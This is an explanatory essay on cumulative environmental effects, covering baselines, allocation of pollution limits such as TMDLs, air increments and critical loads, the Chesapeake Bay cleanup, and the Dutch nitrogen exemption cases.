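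The last step is to check the predictions. When Canada planned to widen the Trans-Canada Highway in Banff National Park, the assessors proposed underpasses for wildlife but doubted that large carnivores would use them. They recommended monitoring the crossings for several years and building an overpass if the animals stayed away. A later review of wildlife movements led to a recommendation to build two overpasses immediately. Monitoring can correct a mistaken prediction, but only for the components and places that someone has chosen to monitor.

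### Shifting baselines

The baseline could be the component's condition today, its condition at some time in the past, or its probable future condition without the project. The last helps in deciding whether to approve the project because it isolates what the project would change, but it does not show how much damage has already occurred.

An illustrative table in the Council on Environmental Quality's handbook shows the difference a baseline makes. Past actions have destroyed 78 percent of an area's original wetlands, and a new project would destroy 0.5 percent of those that remain. Measured from today, the project causes a small loss in what may look like a healthy landscape, but measured from before settlement, it adds to the 78 percent already lost. With other current and future losses included, the table puts the total at 95 percent, although the yearly rates it gives produce only about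 82 percent.

An earlier baseline makes the total damage look worse, but it also makes the project's own share look smaller. Since only 22 percent of the original wetlands remain, the project's 0.5 percent of the remaining area is 0.11 percent of the original area. An assessor who reports only the share may therefore make the project look better by using an older baseline.

People can also lose sight of past damage through a *shifting baseline*, without anyone choosing a misleading one. In a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995), the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that researchers in each generation treat the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measure later losses from that point. The next generation then starts again from the reduced stocks.

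Suppose a fish stock of 1,000 tonnes shrinks by 20 percent over each generation of scientists. After four generations, about 410 tonnes remain, a loss of 59 percent. Yet each generation correctly measures a decline of only 20 percent.

Older records can correct this, but they are often patchy or informal. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, Pauly complains that many fisheries scientists dismiss information about the past as anecdotal. For part of New Mexico's Jemez Mountains, though, researchers had old maps and aerial images, which showed that the total length of roads increased twelvefold between 1935 and 1981. Where there are no such records, an assessor may have to choose between a precise recent baseline and a rough older one. The recent one will look more scientific, but if most of the damage happened earlier, the older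 one will give a better idea of the total.

### Whether past damage counts

In the United States, the treatment of past damage became a legal dispute. Grothaus's *Questionable authority* describes *Lands Council v. Powell*, a case about a timber sale the US Forest Service had proposed. The agency had discussed the effects of earlier logging only in general terms. In an opinion finalized in January 2005, the federal appeals court for the western states indicated that the agency should have discussed earlier projects separately. This would have helped the public judge which logging methods could aid the planned restoration of the forest with the least harm.

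Five months later the Council's chairman, James Connaughton, told agencies in *Guidance on the Consideration of Past Actions in Cumulative Effects Analysis* (2005) that they usually didn't need to do this. He argued that the law is forward-looking, so past actions matter only as far as they help an agency decide about the new one. Agencies could generally describe the present combined effects of past actions "without delving into the historical details of individual past actions". They had to examine the actions individually only if they couldn't describe the combined effect otherwise.

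Grothaus objected that this would remove the lessons of earlier projects from the decision and encourage officials to take existing damage for granted. He also argued that courts should give the memorandum little weight, partly because the statute does not authorize the Council to issue binding interpretations. In two 2006 cases, the appeals court again required agencies to describe the effects of relevant past actions rather than just list them, although two lower courts had deferred more to the memorandum.

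The dispute combines two questions: whether an agency must describe past projects individually, and whether the damage they caused counts towards the total. Connaughton's answer to the first is reasonable in many cases. An agency doesn't need the history of every drained field to report that 78 percent of the wetlands are gone, and that figure is enough to show that the rest may be in danger. The individual histories matter when officials want to know which practices caused the damage, as in the logging case, or who should now reduce their share.

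On the second question, Grothaus identifies a real danger. The memorandum did not direct agencies to ignore past damage, but they can measure its present effects only by comparing today's conditions with earlier ones. An agency that describes only the forest's current state cannot distinguish the effects of past logging from the forest's natural condition.

The Council on Environmental Quality has since withdrawn the memorandum, and the regulation it interpreted is no longer in force. But anyone who assesses cumulative effects still has to decide how to treat past damage. The Eagle Terrace assessors used more than one baseline, comparing four versions of the valley: before extensive development, at the time of the study, in the future without the project, and in the future with it. They reconstructed the first by removing all the developments from a computerised map. The difference between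 the first and last versions gives the total change, and the difference between the two futures gives the project's contribution.

The assessment should count earlier damage even if others did it decades ago, because the fish have lost the same amount of water whether the farmer who took it arrived last year or in 1950. An applicant may still reasonably object that it is unfair to make newcomers pay for all of that damage.

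## Setting a limit on the total and sharing it out

Newcomers who object to making up for old damage are disputing their share, and a regulator can't settle shares without knowing how much there is to divide. The regulator therefore needs both a limit on the total effect and an *allocation*, which divides that total among the people who contribute to it. On the hypothetical river, the limit on withdrawals was 40 units because the fish needed the other 60. Many real limits are less closely tied to what the fish need.

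### Natural thresholds and chosen limits

Some limits follow a response threshold. The 70 percent limit in Duinker and Greig's stream, for example, does not depend on public opinion. Other limits depend on how much change people will accept. Annoyance at aircraft noise rises gradually, so an authority has to pick a level, and two towns can reasonably pick different ones.

People use the word "threshold" for both. Duinker and Greig quote Ziemer, who remarked in 1994 that people often look for thresholds because they want an activity to go ahead unhindered until regulation becomes necessary. The threshold then turns out to be "the point at which the public becomes adequately alarmed and demands action". That point may come too late if the public can't see the damage.

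Duinker and Greig accept that consultation can produce workable limits for social and cultural components, but not for biological ones. If the users of the stream all agreed to take 80 percent of the water, the fish would still die.

Biologists often don't know where the threshold is. Duinker and Greig say that assessors may have to assume that there is none, or that damage rises in a straight line with stress. A single project's assessment doesn't have the resources for the research that could find the threshold. Until somebody does that research, a regulator has to decide how much risk of crossing the threshold to accept, so even a limit meant to match a natural threshold is partly a choice.

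### A daily load for a river

The US Clean Water Act requires states to identify waters that remain too polluted even after ordinary controls. For each, the state must calculate a *total maximum daily load* (TMDL), the largest amount of a pollutant that can enter the water without violating its quality standard. States and EPA did little about this until lawsuits pushed them to act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act and Pollutant Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*.

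EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* gives the calculation as:

TMDL = ΣWLA + ΣLA + MOS

WLA is the share of one *point source*, such as a sewage works that discharges through a pipe and needs a permit. LA is a share for *diffuse sources*, such as rain washing fertiliser off fields, and for natural background pollution. MOS is a margin of safety for errors in predicting how the water will respond. The standard depends partly on whether the state chooses to have a river fit for trout or only for boats. The load that will meet the standard is then a scientific estimate.

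Suppose, with invented numbers, that a river can take 1,000 kilograms of nitrogen a day. The state reserves 100 as a margin and assigns 500 to farms and other diffuse sources, which leaves 400 for sewage works. The eight sewage works discharge 60 each, or 480 in total, which exceeds their share by 80.

The operators could argue that the river receives only 980 kilograms in total, less than it can take. They would be right if the state's estimates are correct, but if the true capacity is 950, the river is already overloaded. Whether the load is within the limit depends on the size of the safety margin, so an official who wants to avoid a fight with the operators could bring it within the limit by cutting the margin to 20 kilograms.

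### Three ways to divide the plants' share

If the state keeps its margin, somebody has to cut 80 kilograms of nitrogen. Suppose four of the plants can cut it for $2 a kilogram, while the other four, which are older and more cramped, can cut it for $10.

With *equal cuts*, each plant reduces its discharge by 10 kilograms, to 50. This looks fair when the plants are alike, but it is hard on an operator who has just paid to bring a plant down from 100 to 60 and now has to cut another 10.

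Under *first come, first served*, the six oldest plants keep their 60 kilograms each, the seventh may discharge 40, and the eighth may discharge nothing. Existing operators can plan with confidence, but newcomers bear the whole burden, even for damage that began before they arrived. The total cost also depends on which plants happened to come last.

With *trading*, the state gives each plant an allowance of 50 kilograms and lets the operators buy and sell. The four plants that can cut cheaply each cut 20 kilograms and sell their spare allowances to the other four, which make no cuts. At a price of $6 a kilogram, each buyer pays $60 a day instead of the $100 that cutting would cost. Each seller spends $40 on cuts and receives $60.

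| Rule | Daily discharge of each plant | Daily cost of the cuts |
|---|---|---:|
| Equal cuts | 50 kg from all eight | $480 |
| First come, first served | 60 kg from six, 40 kg from one, none from one | $160 to $800 |
| Trading | 40 kg from four, 60 kg from four | $160 |

All three rules meet the limit, and trading does so at the lowest cost. But trading treats a kilogram as equally damaging wherever it enters the river. If the four buyers all discharge into one slow bend, that bend receives 240 kilograms instead of the 200 it would receive under equal cuts, which may harm the fish there even though the total is within the limit. The initial allowances are also valuable, and trading doesn't settle who should receive them. If a state gave them all to the oldest plants, newer plants would have to buy allowances from those plants to operate.

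The operators may also ask why the farms get to keep 500. If farmers cut 80 kilograms, no plant would have to change anything, and the farmers may do it more cheaply. But the state has less control over farms than over plants. EPA explains that discharge permits must be consistent with the plants' shares, while cuts in diffuse pollution depend on a mix of regulations, subsidies and voluntary programmes. An archived page, EPA's *Total Maximum Daily Loads (303d)*, calls the limits "not self-implementing". If the farms discharge 600 kilograms, the river will have no margin left even if all eight plants obey their permits.

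### Increments of pollution in clean air

An air-quality *increment* is the largest rise in a pollutant's concentration that the law allows above the baseline in a clean area. The baseline is generally the concentration when the first large polluter submits a complete permit application. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Basic Information* explains that national standards also set a maximum concentration for each pollutant everywhere. If those were the only limits, companies could pollute the air in a rural valley until it was as bad as the law allows in a city.

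The increment depends on the area. For particles up to ten micrometres across, the Nevada Division of Environmental Protection's *Increment Tables* give a daily maximum of 8 micrograms per cubic metre in pristine or wilderness areas and 30 in ordinary areas. If the air in an ordinary valley holds 40 micrograms on the baseline date, new sources may together raise that to 70, although the national daily standard is 150. If the baseline were 135, they could add only 15, because the total may not exceed the national standard.

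The limit of 70 micrograms reflects Congress's decision that clean places should stay fairly clean, not a sharp change in effects on the lungs at that level. This makes it a good example of a limit that is useful without following a natural threshold. But because the baseline is recent, pollution from before the first application doesn't count against the increment.

Stensvaag (2006), in *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, examined three decades of the programme and found that, in practice, officials rarely measured the baseline and never recorded a local ceiling. They used computer models to estimate how much of the increment the known sources had used up. Stensvaag thought models were needed to predict the effect of a new factory, but found it perverse to rely on them for current air quality, which could be measured.

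The accounting also allowed the total to exceed the limit. In an example EPA published in 1980, a factory has permission to emit 600 tons of sulphur dioxide a year but has lately emitted 300 because demand is weak. When a second company applies for a permit, its consultants may count only the 300 tons. The first factory can then return to 600 when business improves. Both companies would be obeying their permits, but their combined emissions could exceed the limit the permits were supposed to protect.

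Congress did not say how to divide an increment among applicants. EPA chose first come, first served, though it admitted that this might not be adequate in the long run. Stensvaag found that the practice persisted almost everywhere. In 1981 EPA approved a change to one state's rules that used up to 87.3 of the 91 micrograms available for sulphur dioxide over a day. New York's policy, by contrast, prevented any one project from taking more than 25 percent of an annual increment, or 75 percent of a short-term one, without clearance from a senior official. When two states disputed an increment at their border, EPA gave half to each.

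Cars, wood stoves and minor factories also use up the increment after the baseline date, which makes it harder to divide. In 1991 EPA approved an Alaskan permit programme that allowed a minor source to get a permit even if it caused an increment to be exceeded, on the understanding that the state would correct the violation afterwards. Regulators have also excused large sources whose predicted contribution falls below a "significant impact level", much as the Dutch government has exempted small deposits of nitrogen.

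### Critical loads for acid and nitrogen

European governments took a different approach, using *critical loads* for air pollution that falls on soil and lakes. A critical load is the largest deposit of a pollutant that, as far as anyone knows, does no significant harm to a chosen sensitive part of the environment. Nilsson and Grennfelt set out the idea in *Critical Loads for Sulphur and Nitrogen* (1988), the report of a workshop in Sweden, where acid rain had killed fish in many lakes.

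For acid, the critical load depends largely on the rock. Minerals in the soil weather and release substances that neutralise acid. Limestone does this quickly and granite slowly, so the same acid rain may be harmless in one valley and leave the next without fish. An assessor estimates how much acid the soil can neutralise each year while the water stays fit for the species in question.

Nitrogen also acts as a fertiliser, which lets grasses crowd out plants that are used to poor soil. For a forest, a simple version of the calculation adds up the ways in which nitrogen can safely leave or stay put:

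critical load = removal in timber + storage in soil + loss to the air as gas + acceptable leaching

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these come to 4, 1, 2 and 3 kilograms per hectare a year. The critical load is then 10, so a forest that receives 11 exceeds it. The first three terms describe trees, soil and bacteria, but "acceptable" leaching depends on what the assessor wants to protect. If the assessor accepts 5 kilograms of nitrogen draining into the groundwater instead of 3, the critical load rises to 12 and the same forest is within its limit.

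A critical load can be exceeded long before damage is visible, because soil can absorb acid for decades before its reserves run out. Recovery may be equally slow. This makes the limit useful as an early warning, but it fits poorly with Ziemer's alarmed public, since people may see a healthy forest and no reason for alarm.

Critical loads also changed how governments divided up emission cuts. Under the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, every party promised to cut sulphur by the same 30 percent. The 1994 Oslo Protocol set different targets for different countries. Negotiators compared maps of sulphur deposition with maps of critical loads, and used a computer model to look for the cheapest combination of cuts that would bring deposition closer to the critical loads. A country upwind of sensitive lakes might therefore have to cut more than a country whose pollution fell on limestone or into the sea.

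The negotiators worked from a scenario that closed 60 percent of the gap to the critical loads, because closing all of it everywhere at once would have been too expensive or technically impossible. So the treaty contained two limits, one based on estimates of what the soil could bear and a looser one that governments would sign.

### The Chesapeake Bay since 2010

The Chesapeake Bay, on the east coast of the United States, is a large test of whether a total limit works when many sources share it. Nitrogen and phosphorus from six states and Washington, D.C. feed algae that leave parts of the Bay with too little oxygen for fish. Sediment smothers oysters and blocks light from underwater grasses. The states nearest the Bay signed voluntary cleanup agreements in 1983, 1987 and 2000. In 2010 EPA set a total maximum daily load for the whole Bay, with a 2025 deadline for having all the necessary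 measures in place.

They met the target for sediment, came close for phosphorus and fell far short for nitrogen. The Chesapeake Bay Program's *Chesapeake Bay watershed jurisdictions continue working toward nitrogen and phosphorus goals* gives these estimates of the amounts entering the Bay:

| Pollutant | 2009 | 2025 | Target | Share of planned cut achieved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nitrogen (million pounds) | 297.1 | 252.7 | 219.5 | 57% |
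| Phosphorus (million pounds) | 16.8 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 90% |
| Sediment (billion pounds) | 18.8 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 100% |

*Decades Later, Big Gap Persists For Key Chesapeake Bay Pollution Goals* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that all three deadlines for reducing nutrients in the bay were missed.

The shortfall is uneven. Maryland reports that it achieved 99 percent of its nitrogen goal, and West Virginia reports that it met all of its goals. The Commonwealth of Virginia's *2025 Chesapeake Bay and Virginia Waters Clean-Up Plan* (2025) reports that Virginia reached 91 percent of its nitrogen goal. Most of the gap is therefore elsewhere, above all in Pennsylvania, which has much farmland in the Bay's basin but no Bay shoreline. Its residents pay for cuts that largely benefit people downstream. Even so, its governor says the state has reduced nitrogen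 ten times as much in the past five years as in the decade before.

The difference between point sources, such as sewage works, and diffuse sources, such as farmland, explains more of the uneven progress than differences between states. Upgrades to sewage works have produced 64 percent of the nitrogen cuts since 2009. *Achieving Water Quality Goals in the Chesapeake Bay* (STAC, 2023), a report by the Bay programme's scientific advisers, estimates that annual nitrogen from diffuse sources fell by only 3.5 million pounds between 2009 and 2021, or 9 percent of the total reduction. Diffuse sources supplied the largest cuts between 2020 and 2025, but they remain the main source of nutrients.

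STAC identified two reasons for the slow progress. The first is that voluntary programmes don't persuade enough people to change what they do. Virginia's plan, for instance, called for careful fertiliser management on about 553,000 acres of urban land. The state conservation department's slides on the STAC report show that by July 2023 only 29,350 acres were managed this way, most of them golf courses. Voluntary participants accounted for 138 acres.

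The second reason is that the measures may reduce pollution less than the models predict. *Watershed Components of the CESR Report* (Stephenson, 2023) reports that farmers at Smith Creek, one of the programme's showcase areas, quadrupled the number of conservation measures over three decades. But the number of livestock also grew, and measured nitrogen in the creek went up. A strip of trees beside a stream can catch some of the nitrogen from manure, but a large enough increase in livestock will outweigh that reduction.

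Easton, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *The nonpoint source challenge*, link this to places where more nutrients come in, mainly through feed and fertiliser, than go out in farm products. They suggest focusing on the land that pollutes most and giving farmers stronger incentives to change. Spreading the same subsidies over every farm would leave the surplus in place.

These findings also cast some doubt on the 2025 results, because the programme estimated them with models that credit each measure with an expected reduction. Measurements do show less pollution entering the Bay, but the Chesapeake Bay Program's *Chesapeake Bay Water Quality Shows Mixed Results* (2025) reported that water quality had changed little since the previous assessment. The University of Maryland's latest report card was more positive, giving the Bay a C+, its best grade in 40 years, according to the Chesapeake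 Bay Foundation's *Is the Chesapeake Bay the Best It's Ever Been?*.

The Chesapeake Bay Program's partners approved a revised *Chesapeake Bay Watershed Agreement* in December 2025. They will keep working towards the existing targets until 2030, revise them by the end of that year, and aim to meet the new ones by 2040. The agreement is voluntary. The law professor Jon Mueller told Inside Climate News that it leaves EPA's legal authority unchanged but fails to strengthen accountability (*After Missing 2025 Goals, Chesapeake Bay Leaders Agree on Longer Timeline*).

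Federal support has become less certain. In September 2026 President Trump rescinded the 2009 executive order that had organised the federal side of the cleanup (Willis, 2026, *Trump rescinds Obama-era order that overhauled Chesapeake Bay cleanup*). Two months later federal regulators said they were not withdrawing (Willis, 2026, *After Trump order targeted Chesapeake Bay cleanup, feds say they remain committed*).

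The Bay has had a scientific limit, a detailed allocation and regular accounts for fifteen years. Discharges fell where officials could write a share into a permit. The share for most farmland appeared only in a plan, and no individual farmer had to meet it.

### A limit without a number

Nobody knows how much synthetic chemical pollution the planet can withstand in total. *A Safe Operating Space for Humanity* (Rockström et al., 2009) proposed nine *planetary boundaries*, limits on human disturbance of processes such as the climate and the nitrogen cycle. It listed chemical pollution as one of the nine but gave no figure for it. Later work renamed this boundary *novel entities*, a category that includes synthetic chemicals, plastics and genetically modified organisms.

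In *Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution* (2013), Persson, Breitholtz and colleagues gave an early and quite strict definition of the danger. They said that a chemical threatens a planetary boundary if it disrupts a vital Earth process, if nobody discovers this until the problem is global, and if the effect is hard to reverse. CFCs are the standard example. Manufacturers valued these gases because they were stable and hardly toxic, and researchers found only decades later that they destroyed the ozone layer. Most pollutants, including many that make people ill, would not meet all three conditions.

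In *Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* (2022), Persson, Carney Almroth and colleagues could not calculate a safe quantity, so they instead looked for signs of trouble at each stage from production to release to effects on the Earth. They noted that chemical production had grown fiftyfold since 1950 and that manufacturers had registered some 350,000 chemicals and mixtures for sale. They judged that the boundary had been crossed because production and releases were growing faster than the world's capacity to assess and monitor them.

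Their argument can be set out in steps:

1. Some novel entities can cause global damage that is hard to reverse.
2. Only assessment and monitoring can identify those entities before they do so.
3. Production and releases are outpacing assessment and monitoring.
4. So the world is running a growing risk of damage that nobody will notice in time.
5. A world that runs such a risk is outside its safe operating space.

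The first four steps are plausible, and CFCs support the first two. The fifth is more debatable because it changes the meaning of a boundary from a limit on what the environment can absorb, such as a river's capacity, to a limit on what laboratories have the budget to test. Governments could in principle get back within that limit by hiring toxicologists, without removing any chemicals from the environment. A defender could reply that crossing a boundary was always supposed to mean entering a zone of higher risk, and that releasing untested chemicals is risky even if they turn out to be harmless.

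Critics have also questioned whether chemicals have a global boundary. In *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis* (2012), Nordhaus, Shellenberger and Blomqvist argued that six of the nine processes, including chemical pollution, have no global tipping point of their own. The effects of chemical pollution are mostly local or regional, and the right amount of a pesticide depends on its benefits and harms. This is a good objection to treating all chemicals as one quantity, but it is weaker for chemicals such as CFCs, which had a global effect.

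*Earth Beyond Six of Nine Planetary Boundaries* (Richardson et al., 2023) sets the boundary at zero percent of synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety testing. The world is clearly over that limit. Each manufacturer can see from the limit what it has to do, which it could not see from a vague warning about production.

But defining the boundary this way also turns a limit on the total back into a test of one product at a time. If manufacturers tested every chemical and each passed, the world would be back within the boundary, yet people could still take in doses that are harmless separately but not together. A regulator could prevent that by applying a hazard index to chemicals that act in the same way. To do so, it would need a safe level for each chemical and a record of people's exposure to it, and nobody has either for most of the 350,000 chemicals.

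## When a contribution counts as too small to matter

A *negligible-contribution rule* exempts contributions below a set size from assessment or permission. Almost every regulator needs one. If officials had to study the effect of every new garden shed on the nearest river, they would have too little time to assess factories, and the study would often cost the owner more than the shed. The EU's AI Act leaves low-risk systems largely unregulated for similar reasons.

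In the Netherlands, the exempt amount is close to zero. Officials count a project's nitrogen if it deposits as little as 0.005 mol a year on a hectare of protected nature, which is 0.07 grams spread over an area larger than a football pitch. According to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet* (2026), in practice every project that emits nitrogen needs a permit, and even low-emission projects and events cannot go ahead because there is no room for more nitrogen.

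A generous exemption has the opposite problem. Suppose the authorities on the hypothetical river, which can spare 40 units of water, exempt anyone who takes less than half a unit. If 82 people each take 0.49 units, they use up the whole 40 without a single permit. The exemption is safe only if

number of exempt contributions × size of the cut-off ≤ room left under the limit

If larger users have already taken all 40 units, no room is left, and no cut-off, however small, passes this test. Exempt users can also keep the total too high after officials have started to reduce it. If officials buy out a factory that takes ten units and 21 newcomers then take 0.49 each, the fish are no better off.

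### The Dutch programme of 2015

Natura 2000 is the EU's network of protected nature sites. If a project could significantly affect one of these sites, alone or in combination with other projects, Article 6(3) of the Habitats Directive allows authorities to approve it only once they are certain it will not harm the site's integrity. This was hard to show in the Netherlands. In *The Nitrogen Approach Program/PAS*, slides about the case at the Council of State (the country's highest administrative court), Uylenburg reports that nitrogen exceeded the critical load at 118 of 161 sites. Agriculture produced 61 percent of the country's nitrogen emissions, mostly from manure.

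In July 2015 the government began a six-year programme to restore the sites while allowing economic growth. It estimated how far nitrogen deposition would fall from cleaner barns, better ways of spreading manure and trends already under way, and it also counted on restoration work at the sites. It made part of the expected fall available to new projects. A single assessment of the whole programme replaced the separate nitrogen assessment each project would have needed. Livestock farms could use 60 percent of their share immediately and the rest after three years.

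The smallest projects needed no permit. The EU Court of Justice's judgment on the programme, *Coöperatie Mobilisation for the Environment e.a* (2018), describes the rules. The cut-off was 1 mol per hectare a year, but it dropped automatically to 0.05 mol for a site when 5 percent or less of the room for exempt projects remained on any hectare of sensitive habitat there. Farms and certain other businesses had to notify the authorities before starting an exempt project that would deposit more than 0.05 mol, and officials kept a register.

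The design was careful. If a forest can bear 10 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, or about 714 mol, one exempt project would use at most 0.14 percent of that. The register and the automatic drop were meant to handle large numbers of such projects.

But the expected benefits were also modest. According to Uylenburg's slides, the programme would make a difference of 50 mol per hectare a year by 2020. Fifty-six projects each adding 0.9 mol a year to the same hectare would cancel that out. The programme therefore depended on the reductions actually occurring where the new projects were.

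### What the courts rejected

Environmental groups challenged six permits for livestock farms near a protected site in the south of the country. In May 2017 the Council of State referred questions to the EU Court of Justice, which answered them on 7 November 2018 in joined cases C-293/17 and C-294/17.

The EU Court had no objection in principle to assessing many projects together, provided that no reasonable scientific doubt remained about harm from any of them. It thought that assessing them together made it possible to "examine better the cumulative effects". It also accepted that a country could exempt projects below a cut-off. *The impact of the Division’s PAN decision*, an analysis by the law firm Stibbe, explains that the national court had to be convinced that the exempt projects would not harm the sites.

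The Court did not allow the government to count reductions that were still uncertain. Landmark Chambers' *CJEU gives judgment in habitats nitrogen deposition case* quotes the passage, which excludes the expected benefits of any measure if they "are not certain at the time of that assessment". This exclusion applies to the programme's own measures and to trends outside the programme.

On 29 May 2019 the Council of State held that the Dutch programme failed this test. According to Stibbe, the government had not yet carried out some of the restoration work, or had not described it well enough. Measures to reduce emissions had not taken effect, and officials could not establish the benefits for each of the one-hectare hexagons they used to calculate deposition.

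The government had also counted some reductions it had to make anyway. The directive requires countries to stop protected sites from deteriorating, whether or not anyone wants to build new farms. If a site needs a reduction of 30 mol to recover, the government cannot treat that 30 mol as room for new farms.

The courts ruled that uncertain future reductions, and reductions that nature already needed, could not justify new deposits. The Council of State struck down the 1 mol and 0.05 mol cut-offs because they relied on those reductions, but it did not rule out cut-offs in general.

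The conditions for a lawful exemption are strict, though. The Council's advisory division set them out in an opinion to the government (Raad van State, 2025). Officials must assess the total deposition from all exempt projects beforehand. Any protective measures they rely on must already be in place by then, and the benefits must be beyond doubt. At a site that already receives too much nitrogen, this comes close to requiring the government to reduce the nitrogen before it exempts any project.

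### The effect on permits

Final permits remained valid after the ruling, but those still open to appeal now needed an individual assessment. Projects below the cut-offs lost their exemption and had no permit. Stibbe reports that these projects included more than 3,300 activities that businesses had notified as the rules required. The minister wanted to authorise these activities after all.

Perversely, a large farm with a final permit could carry on, while a smaller one that had needed no permit because its effect was supposedly negligible was now operating without permission. Projects below 0.05 mol also lost their exemption, but the 3,300 do not include them because their owners never had to notify anyone. In June 2026 the government was still looking for a way to help the farmers who had sent in notifications and had no permit through no fault of their own.

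Germany applies the same directive differently. On 15 May 2019, two weeks before the Dutch ruling, its Federal Administrative Court saw no reason to change a cut-off of 0.3 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year for each project, "even in the case of cumulative loads" (BVerwG's *Press release no. 38/2019 of 15 May 2019* (2019)). That is about 21 mol, more than 4,000 times the amount that Dutch officials now count. The court described the figure as a generally recognised value in nature conservation, but that recognition doesn't show what happens when several projects affect the same place. Ten projects that each deposit 0.29 kilograms, just under the cut-off, would use up 29 percent of what the forest in the earlier example can bear.

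### The scientific argument for a new floor

Dutch politicians have since looked for a cut-off that the courts would uphold. In December 2023 the lower house of parliament asked for a cut-off of 1 mol per hectare per year, on condition that the Council of State gave a positive opinion (Minister voor Natuur en Stikstof's *Problematiek rondom stikstof en PFAS* (2024)). Projects that deposit little nitrogen could benefit considerably. EIB, a research institute for the construction industry, argues in *De casus voor een ondergrens van 1 mol/ha/jaar voor stikstofdeposities* (2025) that the change would greatly help housebuilding.

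The scientific support came from Arthur Petersen, a professor whom the agriculture ministry asked for an expert opinion. He estimated that instruments cannot reliably detect a deposit below roughly 10 mol per hectare a year. To be safe for many years of use, he put the cut-off ten times lower, at 1 mol. Below that, in his view, nobody can distinguish a project's calculated deposit from zero with enough certainty, or show that a particular farm caused it, so the authorities should not hold the farm responsible.

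The argument matters legally because under it the cut-off is a *calculation floor*, a limit on what a model can establish about one source, whereas a threshold is a policy decision to exempt certain projects. The government may adopt a threshold only after assessing the combined effect of the projects it exempts. If 1 mol is a calculation floor, the government can adopt it without that assessment. The state would still have to stop its nature sites from deteriorating, and Petersen would still count the small deposits when estimating the total.

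The advisers at the Raad van State declined to judge the science but found the proposal legally vulnerable. Even if nobody can measure a deposit, experts can calculate it from the size of the source, the weather, the terrain and the distance. Doubling the emissions doubles the deposition, at low levels as well as high ones. Leaving out small deposits therefore always understates the total. The detection limit also changes as instruments improve, so a better sensor could mean that an exempt barn needed a permit even though its emissions had not changed.

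Scientists also disagreed about the floor. In 2020 a committee on nitrogen measurement accepted that the uncertainty in the calculations was far greater than 0.005 mol, but it wanted to keep that figure as the floor because many small emissions could otherwise add up to a large increase. In 2024 the research organisation TNO and the University of Amsterdam found no basis in atmospheric science for any particular floor.

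Petersen is probably right that a calculated deposit of half a mol from one farm is very uncertain, but the total for many farms can be much less uncertain in percentage terms. Suppose the model gives 0.5 mol for each of 100 farms, with a typical error of 0.5 mol either way. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel out. The total is then 50 mol with a typical error of 0.5 × √100 = 5 mol, which is 10 percent, compared with 100 percent for a single farm. If the model errs in the same direction for every farm, the errors don't cancel, but that is a reason to correct the model, not to leave out the farms.

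The Dutch environmental assessment agency, PBL, also expected small deposits to accumulate. Its *Review expertoordeel rekenkundige ondergrens* (2025) warned that under a 1 mol floor, deposition could rise, at least locally, or fall more slowly than expected. The reasoning behind the floor implies that individual applicants could not be responsible for preventing this, so the government would have to do it. A member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, pointed out in a debate that the additional nitrogen would also make it harder for applicants above 1 mol to get a permit. An exemption can therefore also allocate whatever room exists, by giving it to small contributors first.

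Another reviewer, van Wezel, in *Peer review door Annemarie van Wezel nav vragenlijst expertoordeel rekenkundige ondergrens*, disputed Petersen's claim that a small chance of a small effect makes a negligible risk, but also advised against using the national model for individual permits. Van Wezel preferred general measures to reduce emissions, with special attention to permits for the very largest sources. A floor would then be irrelevant. This is attractive because it controls the total directly and spares small projects a distrusted calculation, but it works only if the general reductions happen.

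### The government's conditions in November 2026

On 3 November 2026 the Dutch government announced that it wants to introduce a higher floor on 1 July 2027, half a year earlier than planned. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (2026) lists the conditions:

- The new nitrogen goals and the package of measures must have final approval.
- The rules for zones around vulnerable nature must be in force.
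- The same goes for measures to prevent unwanted regional increases in deposition.

The goals would limit emissions from agriculture, industry and transport and replace legal targets based on critical loads. The sectors have until 2035 to meet the goals, and officials will first measure progress in early 2028.

The agriculture minister, Jaimi van Essen, also wants a rule against approving very many small projects one after another, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet wil kleine stikstofuitstoot eerder vergunningvrij* (2026). The numbers of goats, calves and beef cattle must not rise. Van Essen expects these conditions to deal with the legal risks. Legal experts fear that the courts will strike down the new floor as they did the old exemption.

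The plan depends largely on whether judges accept the new figure as a scientific floor. If they regard it as a threshold, the plan has an obvious weakness, because parliament can approve measures long before they reduce any nitrogen. The exemption would start in July 2027, before the first measurement and eight years before the deadline. The 2015 programme similarly let farmers use reductions that had not happened yet.

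The reductions are also uncertain. The environmental assessment agency concluded in September that the June version of the package could bring the agricultural goal within reach, but only if far-reaching reforms succeed (PBL's *Ambitieus kabinetspakket brengt nieuw stikstofdoel binnen bereik* (2026)). An opinion article later that month, Nature Today's *Het shifting beleidsbaseline-syndroom* (2026), criticized the plans for lacking legal guarantees and the monitoring needed to correct them. The rule against approving many small projects in succession is an improvement because it addresses the total, but officials can apply it only if they know how many exempt projects there are.

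### A small share of a large problem

The Dutch cut-offs are fixed amounts, but developers sometimes propose comparing their contribution with everybody else's instead. A California appeal court considered such a comparison in *Kings County Farm Bureau v. City of Hanford* (1990). The city had approved a coal-fired power plant in the San Joaquin Valley, where ozone pollution was already serious. The environmental report found the plant's emissions of ozone-forming gases insignificant because they were small compared with the area's existing emissions.

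The court rejected that reasoning because it makes a new source look less important the worse the air already is. Suppose a plant emits one ton a day. In a valley where other sources emit ten tons, it produces 9 percent of the total. In a valley where they emit 1,000, it produces 0.1 percent, so a rule that exempts anything under 1 percent would exempt the plant only in the dirtier valley. The court said officials should have considered whether any additional emissions were significant, given how serious the ozone problem was.

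On its own, that could mean nothing is too small to matter once the air is bad. The court in *Communities for a Better Environment v. California Resources Agency* (2002) took a more moderate position. California's guidelines had allowed officials to disregard a project's contribution if environmental conditions would be essentially the same with or without it. The forty-first farmer on the river could pass that test easily. The court struck down the test and held that smaller contributions should count as the existing problem gets worse, but added that one more molecule of pollution in an overloaded area is not automatically significant.

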